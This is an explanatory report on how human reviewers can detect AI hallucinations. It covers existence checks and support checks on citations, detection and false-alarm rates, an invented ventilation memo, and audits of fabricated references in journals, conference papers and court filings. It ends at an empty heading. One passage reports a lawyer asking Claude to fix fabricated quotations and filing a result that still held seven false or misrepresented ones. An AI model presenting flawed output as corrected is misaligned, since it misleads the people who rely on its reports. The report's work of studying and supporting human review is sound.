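# Which AI hallucinations human reviewers can detect, and what this means for human review as a safeguard

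## What it means for a reviewer to be able to detect an error

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use them to draft legal filings, clinical notes, policy papers and business reports. The drafts read fluently, but some of their content is false. Organisations usually deal with this by having a person read the draft before anyone relies on it. The law sometimes requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). How well this review protects people depends on which errors the reviewer can find. A quick web search exposes some of them. Others leave no trace in the text or in the sources it cites, so a careful reader could miss them no matter how long they spent on the draft.

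### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources or events it purports to report. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reserve it for "confident, plausible falsehoods" and trace these to a statistical cause. A model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the training text, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Section numbers, case names and the dates of site visits are much like birthdays in this respect, and a reviewer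 can't rely on bad spelling or grammar to reveal a wrong one.

An ordinary mistake usually alters a real original. If a clerk copies the date 2016 as 2019, anyone who compares the two will see the slip, but a fabricated court decision has no original to compare it with. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) adds that research on human misinformation explains it by cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or deceit, whereas a language model has no intent and no awareness of whether its output is accurate. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also separates hallucination from bad planning. It counts an AI agent as hallucinating if the agent tries to press a button that is not on a web page, but not if it reads the page correctly and then takes a poor next step. In practice, the line between a mistake and a hallucination can be unclear. A wrong total in a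 draft may be miscalculated or invented, and a reviewer who sees only the total cannot tell which. The definition covers both cases, because the draft presents a false total as fact.

Outdated facts should be treated separately from hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factual error rather than a hallucination. The equivalent in office work is a superseded regulation. The document is real and the quotation may be exact, so a reviewer who looks it up will find it and may well stop there, but the reviewer also needs to check the date. Audits can count the two kinds of error separately. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question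 Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that checks on AI answers about European heart guidelines raised 606 flags, of which 284 turned out to be true hallucinations and 37 to be version mismatches.

Researchers disagree most about whether a claim that is true but unsupported counts as a hallucination. In research on automatic summaries, as Liu and colleagues recount, a summary hallucinates if it contains anything the source document does not support, even if the addition is correct. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly counts correct output that nothing in the training data supports. Kalai and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it requires a falsehood. Liu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies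 that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would probably call that a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would not.

They propose naming the reference first, then marking each claim true, false or unknown against it, and counting only the false ones as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues use the training data as one such reference, which suits a laboratory but not an official or a lawyer, who cannot inspect that data. A reviewer can instead check the draft against whatever it purports to report. If a draft attributes a true statement to a report that does not contain it, the draft misdescribes the report, and that is a hallucination. If it makes the same statement without a source, the statement is only an unsupported claim, meaning one for which the draft gives no adequate evidence, whether or not it is true.

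### The reviewer, the time and the access

A reasonable reviewer is a competent, conscientious person with ordinary time and access to sources, who is not a specialist in every subject the text covers. This standard is deliberately set between a manager who signs without reading and a hypothetical expert in every subject who has a month to check the text.

An error is detectable if a given reviewer could find it with the time, access and knowledge they have, so detectability depends on the reviewer's circumstances as well as the error. For example, a lawyer can expose an invented judgment in minutes with a legal database, but not without access to one. Gaube and colleagues' framework for human oversight of AI in general gives three conditions for successful monitoring: cues that point to the error must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly.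 Training and motivation help with noticing and interpreting cues, but they cannot supply missing ones.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of access to search results while keeping the text the same. In the experiment, 560 people in the United States rated the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the question and answer, another also saw three Google results, and a third ran their own search. Flagrantly false answers averaged 3.01 without search results, 2.65 with the ready-made results and 2.63 with a self-run search. Subtly false answers averaged 3.66, 3.37 and 3.42 respectively. Access helped, but less than one might hope. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, yet the subtly false answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale. The participants were paid to take the survey and had no stake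 in the outcome, so a professional whose name goes on the document might check more carefully.

The definition should include the time a reviewer has. An error that would take two days to expose is detectable in principle, but hardly by someone with forty minutes and five more drafts waiting. Axios (2026) noted in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

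### Five means of detection

A reviewer has five ways of finding an error, and for most reviewers they cost more in roughly the order below.

Reading the text alone is the easiest way to check it. This can expose a contradiction between two paragraphs, a total that does not follow from the figures beside it, or a statement that clashes with common knowledge. It cannot show whether the draft describes anything outside the page accurately. People do rely on this method. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), about two thirds of the participants reported having met hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Looking for poor quality catches badly made hallucinations but can miss plausible ones. One participant who had noticed none added, "I can't rule out being affected". In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the group that had only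 the text to go on rated subtly false answers only a third of a point below true ones.

An existence check means looking up whether a cited regulation, case or paper exists. It takes minutes and little expertise, and the result is close to conclusive when there is a complete public register. If the register has gaps, as with unpublished decisions or internal circulars, a failed search is only grounds for suspicion. A successful search confirms that the document exists but doesn't verify anything about its contents.

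To verify the contents, the reviewer needs a support check, which means reading the cited source to see whether it supports the claim. The annotation rules in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) separate this from checking that the source exists. A law graduate checked every law and precedent that AI models mentioned in their exam answers. If a mention gave only a name or number, the graduate marked it as a hallucination when it matched no actual law or precedent. If it included a quotation, the graduate compared the wording with the original. The study's hallucination rates, 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents, combine both kinds of error, but a reviewer who only confirmed that each law existed would have missed every misquotation of a real one.

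Support checks work best on outright contradiction. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when its source places it in Paris. A reviewer with both texts open can easily see the conflict. If the summary instead adds a detail that the source never mentions, the reviewer can tell that it is unsupported but needs other knowledge to decide whether it is true. A support check also cannot establish that the source itself is right or still in force.

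Domain expertise fills part of that gap. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI answers about papers they had written themselves. One answer said that a diffractive optic, a component that shapes light, works through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. An outsider would see nothing unusual in that sentence. The scientist objected that these processes are not the principle behind the device, which works by diffraction, as its name implies.

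Expertise also has limits. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical experts to rule on disputed passages from chatbot answers to health questions. In 12% of judgments, the experts said they needed more research, and when two of them ruled on the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time. Earlier checks had mostly conflicted on these passages, so experts may agree more often on ordinary text. An expert can also know what is usual in a field without knowing what happened at a particular place and time. A reviewer who happens to be a specialist may spot an error faster than anyone could look it up, but a reasonable reviewer without that expertise has to realise that a specialist is needed and then find one.

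The last and most demanding way to detect an error is independent investigation, which means gathering evidence that is in neither the text nor its cited sources, for example by measuring a room, asking a witness or redoing the work. Shao mentions Whisper, a speech-recognition system from OpenAI that fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations. A clinician who was not in the room cannot identify such a fabrication by rereading the transcript, and would need the recording or the memory of someone who was present. Investigation can also fail, because recordings get deleted and witnesses forget. Reviewers also need a reason to investigate, which a well-written fabrication does not give them.

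All five are hard to apply to an omission, meaning an important fact missing from the text, because there is no sentence to check. One scientist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study worried that readers who did not know a paper closely would not notice that an answer had skipped an important part of it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

An error is detectable if a reviewer could find it. The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers actually find, and it can be far lower than the share they could find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists comment freely on AI answers, then go through them again with a checklist of error types. In the free round, only one scientist noticed fabricated citation details, and only by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong. Eight noticed them with the checklist, according to the study's table, though its text identifies only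 five. The scientists knew these papers better than anyone, so several of them could have found the errors in the first round. The checklist round was also a second look, which may account for some of the gain. In Cecil and Freedman's study, first-pass reviewers found about a fifth of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that reviewers wrongly flag as errors. Anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every statement. The rate can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, ten of them false. A reviewer who flags eight of the false statements and 18 of the 90 true ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Someone must then check all 26 flagged statements, fewer than a third of which are false.

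Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI. They separate sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how ready the person is to report one on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity, which *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) applies to people judging social media posts, carries over to review as

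d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The reviewer with rates of 80% and 20% has a d′ of about 1.7. So does a colleague who catches 95% of errors and flags 48% of correct statements. On the detection rate alone the colleague looks much the better reviewer. By this measure the two are equally good at telling true from false, and the colleague is simply quicker to object. The formula assumes that the evidence for true and false items follows normal curves of equal spread, so it is an approximation.

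Automated checkers can raise many false alarms. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge given the true source found 92% of the errors, but also raised an average of 7.5 false alarms on each error-free answer. In the cardiology audit, 235 of the 606 flags were mistakes by the verifier. False alarms from people also do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, as when a reviewer "corrects" a sentence that was right.

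Whether a flag counts as a false alarm also depends on who wrote the answer key. Cecil and Freedman ran an AI judge over the same chatbot answers that their human reviewers had read. When they scored the judge against the passages on which all the human reviewers agreed, 2% of its flags were correct. After adjudicators ruled on the disputed passages, the figure was 90%. The 90% is probably too high, because the judge's own flags helped determine which passages the adjudicators saw. Even so, most of the apparent false alarms were errors that the people who made the first key had missed.

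### An invented example: the ventilation memo

The following case is invented. An official has to approve a memo on workshop ventilation that an AI tool has drafted. The official is a reasonable reviewer, not a ventilation engineer, and does not know in advance that anything is wrong. The memo has six faults:

- (a) a citation of a regulation that does not exist;
- (b) a citation of a real regulation for a duty which that regulation does not impose;
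- (c) a statement that a fan moving 1,200 cubic metres of air an hour gives six air changes an hour in a room of 20 by 10 by 4 metres;
- (d) a statement, without a source, that inspectors usually accept natural ventilation in such rooms;
- (e) an account of a site inspection that never took place;
- (f) no mention of a rule on stored solvents, which the memo should have covered.

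## Fabricated regulations, cases and references

Line (a) of the ventilation memo cites a regulation that does not exist. Of the memo's six faults, the official is most likely to catch this one, because a citation can be looked up in a public record. The official does have to look it up, since an invented citation rarely looks wrong on the page. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references checked did not exist. The fake references all fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court decisions about AI hallucinations, points out that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to know that a cited case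 exists is to check.

### How an existence check works

A citation usually has four parts that a reviewer can check: an identifier, a title, an author or issuing body, and a date. The reviewer looks up the identifier in the official index and compares the record with the other three parts. If the record doesn't match, or there is none, the reviewer searches for the title. The check ends when the reviewer has opened the document or has good reason to think it doesn't exist.

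For a research paper, the identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers, or a number from an archive such as PubMed. A working identifier is only weak evidence that a citation is real. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list false citations from a leading AI conference, and many of the identifiers in them lead to unrelated articles. If a title search also fails, the reviewer can check the contents page of the journal or proceedings. One citation on the list gives volume 14 of a journal that has no volume 14.

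Software has to express a match as a number, and the choice of number decides what gets through. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each citation against three databases as

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

with each part running from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match, 65 to 79 as a probable one, and anything lower as a hallucination. A citation with the right title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and passes. The NeurIPS list includes real papers credited to invented authors, so a human reviewer should compare every part and not stop at the title.

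Reviewers can check a court case in much the same way. The citation *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026) gives the volume, the series of law reports, the first page, the court and the year. The reviewer looks up that volume and page in a legal database to see whether the case begins there. If a different case does, the reviewer searches for the parties' names and then checks the court's own list of proceedings.

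Searching the index directly is safer than asking an AI research tool whether the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 could tell if references were valid. They were right 38% of the time on average, worse than tossing a coin. Newer tools can do far better, and an AI agent in the LePhantomCite test caught every non-existent citation.

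A regulation has a number, and the authority that made it normally keeps an index of its regulations. The EU's AI Act, for example, is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A reviewer who enters that number in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, should find a regulation on artificial intelligence dated 13 June 2024. The reviewer must also look up the cited article. The AI Act has 113 articles, so a citation of Article 140 would be false even though the act is real.

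For line (a), suppose that the official works in Britain and the memo cites regulation 14 of the "Workshop Ventilation Regulations 2019", a title made up for this example. British regulations of this kind have a year and a serial number, but the memo gives no serial number. The official searches the government's legislation database for the title, then for "ventilation" and "workplace" among the regulations of 2019, and finds neither the title nor anything similar. A wider search turns up the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992, which cover ventilation in regulation 6. The title, year and regulation number all differ from the memo's, so one mistyped digit can't explain the mismatch. The official asks the colleague who ran the AI tool for a copy of the cited regulations. The colleague has none, so the official strikes out the citation.

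All this might take a quarter of an hour and requires no knowledge of ventilation. But it doesn't show whether some real regulation imposes the same duty. To find out, the official would have to read the 1992 regulations or ask someone who knows them.

### Why a regulation is harder to rule out

A published paper or judgment normally keeps its title, date and place of publication, but legislators amend regulations, repeal them and replace them under new names. For example, section 4 of the Factories Act 1961 dealt with ventilation in British workshops before the 1992 regulations. An official who searched only current law could mistake a reference to that section for an invention. Charlotin records outdated law separately from invented law. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case of November 2025, a lawyer cited four invented cases and one repealed law in a filing.

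Renumbering can mislead a reviewer further, because an old number can lead to a different article. The EU's main rule against cartels was once Article 85 of its founding treaty, later became Article 81 and is now Article 101. Today's Article 85 concerns Eurojust, an agency for cooperation between prosecutors. A reviewer who looked up an old reference to Article 85 in the current treaty might therefore conclude that an AI tool had made up the cartel rule.

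The reviewer also needs to know which jurisdiction's law to search. Northern Ireland has its own workplace regulations, dated 1993, and in a federal country each state or province may have a separate set. Drafts and guidance can also be confused with regulations. Britain's safety regulator publishes a code of practice alongside the 1992 regulations, and a memo could easily cite a paragraph of the code as a "regulation". That would be a serious error in a legal memo, but not a fabrication, because the cited text exists.

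In *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner*, decided in November 2025, a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such act existed and refused to consider the fraud claims based on it. Because the title named British Columbia, checking that province's statutes was enough to show that the act was invented. But British Columbia does have a Fraudulent Conveyance Act, and a reader who vaguely remembered it could have accepted the false title as real.

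Courts report invented cases much more often than invented statutes or rules. Among 50 decisions that Charlotin dates between 4 and 18 November 2025, 39 involved invented case law and four involved an invented statute or rule. This may be because lawyers cite more cases than statutes, or because courts have more trouble spotting a false statute. The counts can't separate the two explanations.

### When a failed search is enough

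What a failed search proves depends on how often the search misses real documents and on how common fabrications are in the material. If the search never finds a fabricated document, the chance that a citation it failed to find is fabricated is

P = f / (f + m(1 − f))

where f is the share of citations that are fabricated and m is the share of real ones that the search misses.

Xu and colleagues ran one citation-checking tool on two kinds of material, and the results show how much f matters. The tool found no close match for 2,530 of the 2.2 million citations in papers from eight AI and security conferences. Sixteen research assistants searched for these by hand for about a month and found that 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Only 603 (24%) were untraceable. The tool also flagged about half of the citations that language models had produced on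 request. The researchers checked a sample of 400 of these and found that 392 (98%) were fabricated.

The formula explains this difference. In the published papers, about 0.03% of citations were untraceable and the tool failed to match about 0.09% of the others, which gives the 24%. If half the citations are fabricated, P is 98% even when the search misses 2% of real documents.

A fresh AI draft resembles the second kind of material more than the first, though better models fabricate less. Naser found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. At the lowest of these rates, and with a search that misses 2% of real documents, a failed search means an 87% chance that the document is fabricated. Regulations are harder to check because searches miss more of the real ones. If a quick title search missed one real regulation in five, a failed search would mean only a 39% chance of fabrication,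 and the reviewer would have to keep looking.

A reviewer can reasonably conclude that a regulation does not exist if it is missing from a complete official index for the right jurisdiction and period, and the drafter does not provide a copy when asked. The search needs to cover earlier versions and use the subject as well as the title. For a paper or a reported case, the reviewer can go through the volume where it should appear. Xu and colleagues did this for a citation to a 2021 computing conference, reading through the complete proceedings and confirming that the paper was not there.

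Skipping these steps produces false accusations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 citations that an automated search had failed to verify and attributed 78.5% of the failures to errors in extracting the text. Only 5.1% had no close match anywhere. Naser's method did better, but a second check found that eight of the 75 references identified as hallucinations were real.

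A successful search can also mislead. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can acquire an entry once someone has cited it. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a computer hardware paper that several authors had cited. Its volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records, and the team could not find a copy. Legal databases have a similar problem. One published version of a Tennessee decision, *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, carries an editor's note that the opinion discusses nonexistent citations, so a search for one of those case names could bring up this real decision. The reviewer therefore has to open the cited document, not just find its name.

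### Fabrications that passed review

Checking whether a reference exists is simple enough for researchers to do across millions of papers. In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues used AI to check references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their system retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the citation. If the two didn't match, it searched for the reference in four databases, according to CIDRAP. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

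The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers, although some were only weeks old and their publishers may not have known about the fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

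The true total could be lower or higher than 4,046. The system's flags were right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the flagged references do exist. But according to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The exclusion probably affects the total more than the false flags do, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own.

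Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, got a much larger number with a different method. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives of research papers. Some references failed to match even before language models came into wide use, because of formatting faults or gaps in the indexes, so they counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. For PubMed Central, which the *Lancet* audit also used, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice the audit's total for three years. The method estimates how many citations are false but can't identify which ones.

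Reviewers and moderators removed few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv, an archive for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, passed its moderation. Moderators there do not set out to audit references, so this is weak evidence of what they could find. Journals have more opportunity to catch such citations, but when the team followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there.

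Shmatko and colleagues checked 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a selective conference, and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations across 51 of them. They work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used, but they published each citation with the reason for rejecting it, so anyone can repeat the check. They define a hallucinated citation by errors that are common in AI output and rare in human writing, such as blended titles, invented authors or first names guessed from initials. Misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers don't count. This definition is broader than the *Lancet* one because it includes citations that give false authors for a real paper.

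*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that likely either do not exist or have substantially wrong author lists. GPTZero found at least one false reference in one paper in a hundred. The gap partly reflects method, because GPTZero published confirmed examples while *Phantom References* counts what an automated system judged likely. Xu and colleagues checked only titles and confirmed every invalid citation by hand. They found at least one in 1.61% of the 2025 papers at their eight conferences, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. The exact rate is uncertain, but all three audits found false references in papers that had passed peer review.

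Some of the fabricated references in the NeurIPS papers should have been obvious without a search, such as those with authors called "Firstname Lastname" or identifiers ending in XXXX. Each paper had at least three reviewers. Expertise evidently doesn't help if nobody looks at the reference list, which fits the earlier finding that scientists rarely noticed fabricated citations until a checklist prompted them.

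Xu and colleagues' survey suggests that many reviewers don't check references thoroughly. Of the 30 who answered, 76.7% said they don't, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake reference. The sample is small, and the true share who check thoroughly may be even lower because people tend to overstate their diligence. Among all 94 respondents, 91.5% held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations and 3.2% held reviewers responsible. Reviewers who hold authors responsible have little reason to spend much time checking references.

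Checking only a few references is likely to miss a fabricated one, because most affected papers contain very few. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of them had only one or two. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. When time is short, the recent references are the best place to start, since Naser found a fabrication rate of 74.1% when prompts asked for recent work and 55.0% when they asked for foundational work. Software can check every reference cheaply, at about four US cents a paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, and the reviewer then needs to investigate only the references that fail the check.

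### Government reports and court filings

Fabricated references have also appeared in official and commissioned reports, where outsiders often found them after publication. In May 2025 a US presidential commission released a report on children's health, and within a week journalists at NOTUS and other outlets reported problems, including citations of studies that did not exist. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. After errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government became public, GPTZero ran its checker over the report's 141 citations and identified 19 as hallucinations. Checking that each cited source existed before publication could have caught all of these.

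Court filings get closer scrutiny because the other side gains by exposing a false citation. This protection fails when the opponent has no lawyer. In the Connecticut case *Cojom v. Roblen*, the judge said that nobody on the other side could alert the court to the invented cases, and the court had to spend its own time investigating them.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the false material and commented on it, so the decline, though encouraging, can't show how many filings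 contained unnoticed false citations or what share of AI-assisted filings were sound.

Some courts now require lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one US state's rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers have to check the final version. In a Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

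### Could a false reference be a harmless slip?

People caught with a false reference often say that they made a clerical mistake, and sometimes they did. Xu and colleagues at first could not find a 2019 paper by Kenny and Keane, then discovered that it existed under a much longer title. They also concluded that a wrong title in 16 papers probably came from a faulty "cite" button on a website. False references also existed before chatbots. The computing paper missing from the 2021 proceedings was cited in a 2022 article, published before or around the time ChatGPT became available.

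*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that humans rarely invent a citation outright. That seems plausible, but it is weak evidence in an individual case. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri insurance dispute, the insurer blamed its false citations on typing errors and poor eyesight. The judge did not believe this, because whole names, dates and courts were wrong. The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that the errors had a human source, but still imposed a fine and costs.

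The official reviewing the memo doesn't need to know who or what made the mistake. If it was a clerical slip, the drafter should be able to produce the document. One group of NeurIPS authors gave GPTZero the reference they had intended, although its title and most of its authors differed from those in the published citation. If the drafter can't produce the document, the citation has to be removed.

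A claim may still be true even if the reference cited for it is fabricated. NeurIPS said in its defence that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Charlotin likewise told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

According to Retraction Watch, the former medical editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references are central to its conclusions, and would correct a paper with one or two incidental ones. Topaz's approach better reflects whether the findings hold up. But Bauchner and Rivara are right that a false reference is evidence about how the authors worked.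 If they did not look up one source, a reviewer has reason to doubt that they read the others.

A scientific claim that loses its reference is unsupported, but a reviewer can look for other evidence. A statement about what a regulation requires depends much more on its citation, because the duty exists only if a law imposes it. The official could keep the ventilation advice in line (a) as a recommendation, but cannot tell a workshop owner that the law requires it until someone finds a law that does.

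## Real sources that do not support the claim

Line (b) of the ventilation memo cites a real regulation for a duty that the regulation does not impose. An existence check can't catch this error, because the official would find the regulation in the legislation database under the right title, year and number. The official needs to do a support check, comparing the regulation with the sentence that cites it.

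A draft can misuse a real source in four main ways. It may cite the wrong page, such as page 511 when the passage is on page 514. It may alter a quotation or invent one. It may misstate the content, for example by reporting that a court allowed something it refused. Or it may apply a finding too broadly, for example by citing a study of hospital nurses as evidence about all workers. In each case the source exists and is often about the right subject, so a reviewer who only confirms that it exists will miss all four errors.

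Lawyers made these mistakes long before chatbots. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that lawyers have sometimes misquoted or mischaracterised cases, but that citing a nonexistent case was almost unheard of until a few years ago. In AI-assisted filings, misrepresenting real cases may now be more common than citing fake ones. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court's observation from February 2026 that the problem is often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

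Counts of invented references leave these errors out. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York magistrate judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge did not count real cases on the right topic as fabrications, even where the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized" the point of law the court decided. He did call those citations grossly misleading.

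### Reading the regulation behind line (b)

Suppose line (b) states that regulation 6 of the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 requires employers to have every ventilation system examined at least every 14 months. The official already has these regulations open from checking line (a). Regulation 6 requires enough fresh or purified air in enclosed workplaces and, where health or safety makes it necessary, a device that warns people if the ventilation plant fails. It does not specify how often ventilation systems must be examined.

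Before striking out the sentence, the official reads the neighbouring regulations, because a draft can cite the right law but give the wrong regulation number. Regulation 5 covers maintenance, including that of mechanical ventilation systems, but it requires only a suitable system of maintenance where appropriate and does not mention 14 months. The official can now reject the sentence as written. The check has taken perhaps ten minutes and required no knowledge of ventilation.

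The 14-month figure comes from the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, which generally require local exhaust ventilation (equipment that draws away fumes or dust where they arise) to be examined at least that often. Line (b) therefore cites the wrong regulation for a real duty and wrongly extends that duty to all ventilation. The official could not learn this from the cited source, and could not easily judge whether the workshop's own fan counts as local exhaust ventilation, so correcting the sentence takes more knowledge than rejecting it.

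### False quotations in a federal court motion

Lawyers can read the cases they cite and still miss false quotations, as a case from May 2026 shows. Joseph Guy, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, was resisting further questioning in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a lawsuit over mass layoffs in the federal government. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused his motion and listed three quotations in it that did not exist in the cases cited. For one of them, the motion cited a 2018 decision about mobile phones as describing forced production of phones for forensic copying as "highly intrusive".

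The decision, the same court's *Henson v. Turn, Inc* (2018), is free to read, so anyone can repeat the check of whether it supports the claim. The motion gives the correct case number and date. The subject also fits, because Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make two people hand over their phones. A reviewer who skimmed the opinion would probably conclude that it helped Guy.

The word "intrusive" does not appear in its 19 pages. "Invasive" appears, but in a summary of the plaintiffs' arguments about their browsing history. A hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for the judge's own view, since judges often set out each side's case at length before deciding anything. Beeler's own phrase was "significant privacy concerns". If the quotation had been the only problem, the lawyers could have replaced it with that phrase.

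But the case doesn't support the argument either. The plaintiffs in *Henson* accused a company of tracking them online, and the company asked for their phones or complete copies of the contents. Beeler refused under a rule of civil procedure that limits such requests to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. Guy's lawyers cited her decision for a claim about the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, but her opinion doesn't address that amendment. Illston called the argument frivolous. Beeler also wrote that a request to inspect someone's phone might be proper in other circumstances, so a draft that cited *Henson* as a general ban on such inspections would overstate her ruling.

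At least two lawyers handled the draft before the firm filed it. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that Jason Greaves, a partner, wrote the motion with Claude because time was short and sent it to an associate for fact-checking. Greaves told the court that he had reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability" but had not checked the quotations. The opposing lawyers found the fake quotations, along with other sources that did not support the claims they were cited for. Guy's reply brief did not explain the errors, and his lawyer was still unaware of them at the hearing.

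The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) describes a similar problem in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a New York case. The lead lawyer confirmed in a legal database that the cited cases were real and relevant, but nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. Both lawyers checked that each case existed and was on the right subject, which is a weaker test than checking whether it supports the sentence in the draft. AI tools are good at finding or naming sources on the right subject, so a source's relevance is poor evidence that it supports the claim.

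### How much of this software can catch

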